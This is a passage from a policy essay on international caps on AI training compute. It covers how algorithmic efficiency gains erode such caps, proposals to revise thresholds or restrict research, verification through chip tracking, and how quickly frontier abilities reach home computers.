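Frontier models may also be closer to the cap than the drafters thought. McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations, and on December 5, 2026, backslashN (2026) asked in *backslashN's Shortform* whether this was bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring chips. The post adds that the total includes reinforcement learning. A run of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times the proposed cap. If better methods cut the compute needed 3-fold a year, people could legally train a model as good as those in 4.2 years, or in 13 months if the cut were 60-fold a year. The commenter Vladimir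 Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities require, which is unknown.

### Revising the cap and registering smaller clusters

One remedy is to let officials lower the cap quickly. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would stop training runs above a limit. An expert panel would review the limit regularly, and regulators could change it without new legislation. They cite the European Commission's power to change the AI Act's threshold as an example. The Commission had not used that power by October 2026, so the power alone doesn't guarantee timely changes.

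Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad tests of ability to choose the new cap. For example, if a model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations did as well as earlier models trained with 10²⁴, the panel might halve the cap. They wouldn't use the tests to decide whether a particular model is safe, because a test can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to look for. They also want a large safety margin, since the tests are imprecise. Another reason for a margin is that the panel would learn of an improvement only after somebody had trained the more efficient model.

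MIRI's draft allows faster changes. The head of its technical body could change the cap at once if delay posed a security risk, and the change would last 30 days. In 30 days, the operations needed for a given ability fall by about 9% at the slow rate and 29% at the fast one, so the head could act quickly enough to keep up with steady progress. Sudden jumps are harder to handle. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design cut the operations needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the slow rate. The old cap would return after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved the change.

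The same official could lower the limit on unregistered clusters. Cutting it from 16 H100s to eight, which the draft mentions as a possibility, would offset 7.6 months of progress at 3-fold a year, or two months at 60-fold. It would also add many more sites to search for, and MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor even clusters of 16.

Barnett would rather prevent small clusters from forming. Governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would instead rent computing from large data centres, and could require new chips to report their location in order to work. Al Ramiah and colleagues add a global register of chips and hardware-based limits on operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing chip controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years, and say they know of little progress since. Such controls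 would arrive too late at a rate of 60-fold a year.

### Banning efficiency research or publishing it

To keep the cap effective, MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, distributed training, and the design and manufacture of faster AI chips. Officials would classify this research as either controlled, which they would monitor, or banned, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

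Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, which would suggest that someone had done illegal research. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

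The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its recommended plan in the week after July 4, 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario in the group's *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries monitor data centres and limit dangerous training runs, but they make research findings and algorithmic improvements public, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Sharing this research gives companies and countries less reason to race for discoveries, because they can't keep them to themselves.

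Publication would also help governments see how efficient training had become, so they could adjust the limits. But it would give every hidden project the best methods. The plan depends on hidden clusters being too small to use those methods dangerously, an assumption that backslashN questioned. Another commenter in the same thread concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan assumes, so the slowdown couldn't last as long. MIRI's ban would slow hidden projects, but if someone made a secret discovery anyway, nobody else would know that the cap had become too high.

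In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) added options that the United States could adopt alone, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. After that, companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Alternatively, they might have to wait at least nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. Eventually, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a limit on it. These rules don't depend on a cap on operations, so better algorithms wouldn't make them obsolete in the same way. But they rely on the assumption that only a few companies can reach the frontier and that auditors already know which ones.

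### Objections to a cap

Critics doubt that governments would agree to such caps or could verify compliance. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet and propose starting with small steps, such as sharing information. One sign of interest is a July 2026 open letter, reported by Lifland and colleagues, in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

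Countries might still refuse inspections of military data centres. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. New chips would be fairly easy to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Chips already sold would be harder to track. By the earlier estimate, at least 750,000 restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite export controls, enough for more than 45,000 clusters of 16. Most of these chips are probably in larger data centres that are easier to find, but a treaty would have to account for nearly all of them.

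The limits on research could restrict scientific freedom. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that controls on AI would need constant tightening because the main techniques are already well known. They expect governments to eventually decide what research people may share. Scher and colleagues call the ban on research regrettable but necessary, since AI systems would otherwise keep becoming more capable through better algorithms. As a precedent, they cite a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it. That law's constitutionality remains unsettled, and the courts that first heard Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules treated source code as speech. A ban on publishing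 training methods would probably face a similar challenge.

Even a lawful ban would be fragile, because once someone publishes a more efficient method, anyone can use it, as happened with strong encryption. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

A third worry is that the treaty would concentrate power. Two governments would hold vetoes, inspect other countries' data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but think the present course is worse, because a superintelligence under human control might leave one to ten people in charge of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards. People who expect superintelligence soon may accept the treaty's powers as the smaller danger, but the argument is less convincing to those who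 doubt it and see the treaty mainly as a new system of surveillance.

### How soon frontier abilities reach ordinary computers

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so an ability first reaches home computers as a model that someone else has trained. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), the physicist Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND measured how quickly models shrink, using test results for more than 5,000 open models on the site Hugging Face. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. For each date, he took the models that beat a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below, which shows how small a good model could be.

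The model size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. That year probably ended around May 2025, since most of the web pages Puri cites date from then or earlier. The highest score on the list was only 52%, and developers may have tuned some models to the tests. Puri found the same trend on each test separately, so it is less likely that a single flawed test produced it.

Puri then estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of digital crime and manipulation. He based each on a real case, such as the automated accounts that posted about Brexit, and broke it down into pieces of text, images and speech for an AI to generate. He measured the computing power each piece needed on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and ran simulations that varied details such as the length of a post or the size of the model. For every campaign, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a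 desktop computer chip, could handle much of the estimated range. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for the highest estimates.

The study assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out these campaigns, which Puri says nobody has fully proved. It also covers fraud and propaganda, which do much less damage than the catastrophes a training cap is meant to prevent. But it helps explain why governments can't simply keep lowering their limits. Puri also measured ordinary work, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, and every example needed more computing than the harmful campaigns. One academic experiment used enough computing to generate hundreds of millions of fake posts, images or words of speech, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop research like this.

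Puri's rate gives a rough estimate of how long frontier abilities take to reach a home computer. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, and a good home graphics chip has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory, about a thirtieth as much. If models shrink tenfold a year, an equally able one would fit on the chip after 18 months. The best open models are themselves some months behind the frontier, so the total lag would be a little under two years. This estimate extends a trend in middling test scores to much harder abilities, so the true lag could well be longer.

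A training cap does not restrict models that already exist. If one of them turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to control who runs it, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Training leaves copies on many chips, and a developer might secretly keep one. The cap therefore has to be in place before a dangerous model is trained, but there may be no clear warning that it is time to impose one.

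### Using the lag to prepare

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also says the lag is often only a couple of years, but she draws a different conclusion. A policy can target the frontier as it moves, or a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. Toner thinks limits on a fixed ability are bound to fail as its cost falls. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

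Toner would treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Power companies and hospitals could use the best models to improve their computer security. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, arguing that controlling which models exist gets harder as the number of developers grows.

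She supports some delays, such as keeping new models private for a year or two, which lengthens the buffer. By the delay formula, if costs fell 10-fold annually, a measure that made an ability ten times as expensive to reproduce would add about a year. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what people do with the year. It might be long enough to get a vaccine factory ready, but probably not to replace the old software in every hospital.

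In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defence can keep up, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can guard whether or not AI is involved. Toner herself says that preparation may fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once.

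She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to an AI that escapes human control, and she thinks chip controls could help verify agreements between the United States and China on advanced AI. So she doesn't reject the main purpose of MIRI's cap. But her point about falling costs also applies to superintelligence, because it too is a fixed ability. Once people know how to build it, more of them could afford to do so each year. MIRI therefore wants the halt to last until researchers know how to build it safely, which it says could take decades. On the figures above, a cap without limits on research would stay enforceable for two to four years if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, and for about a year at most if it improved 60-fold.
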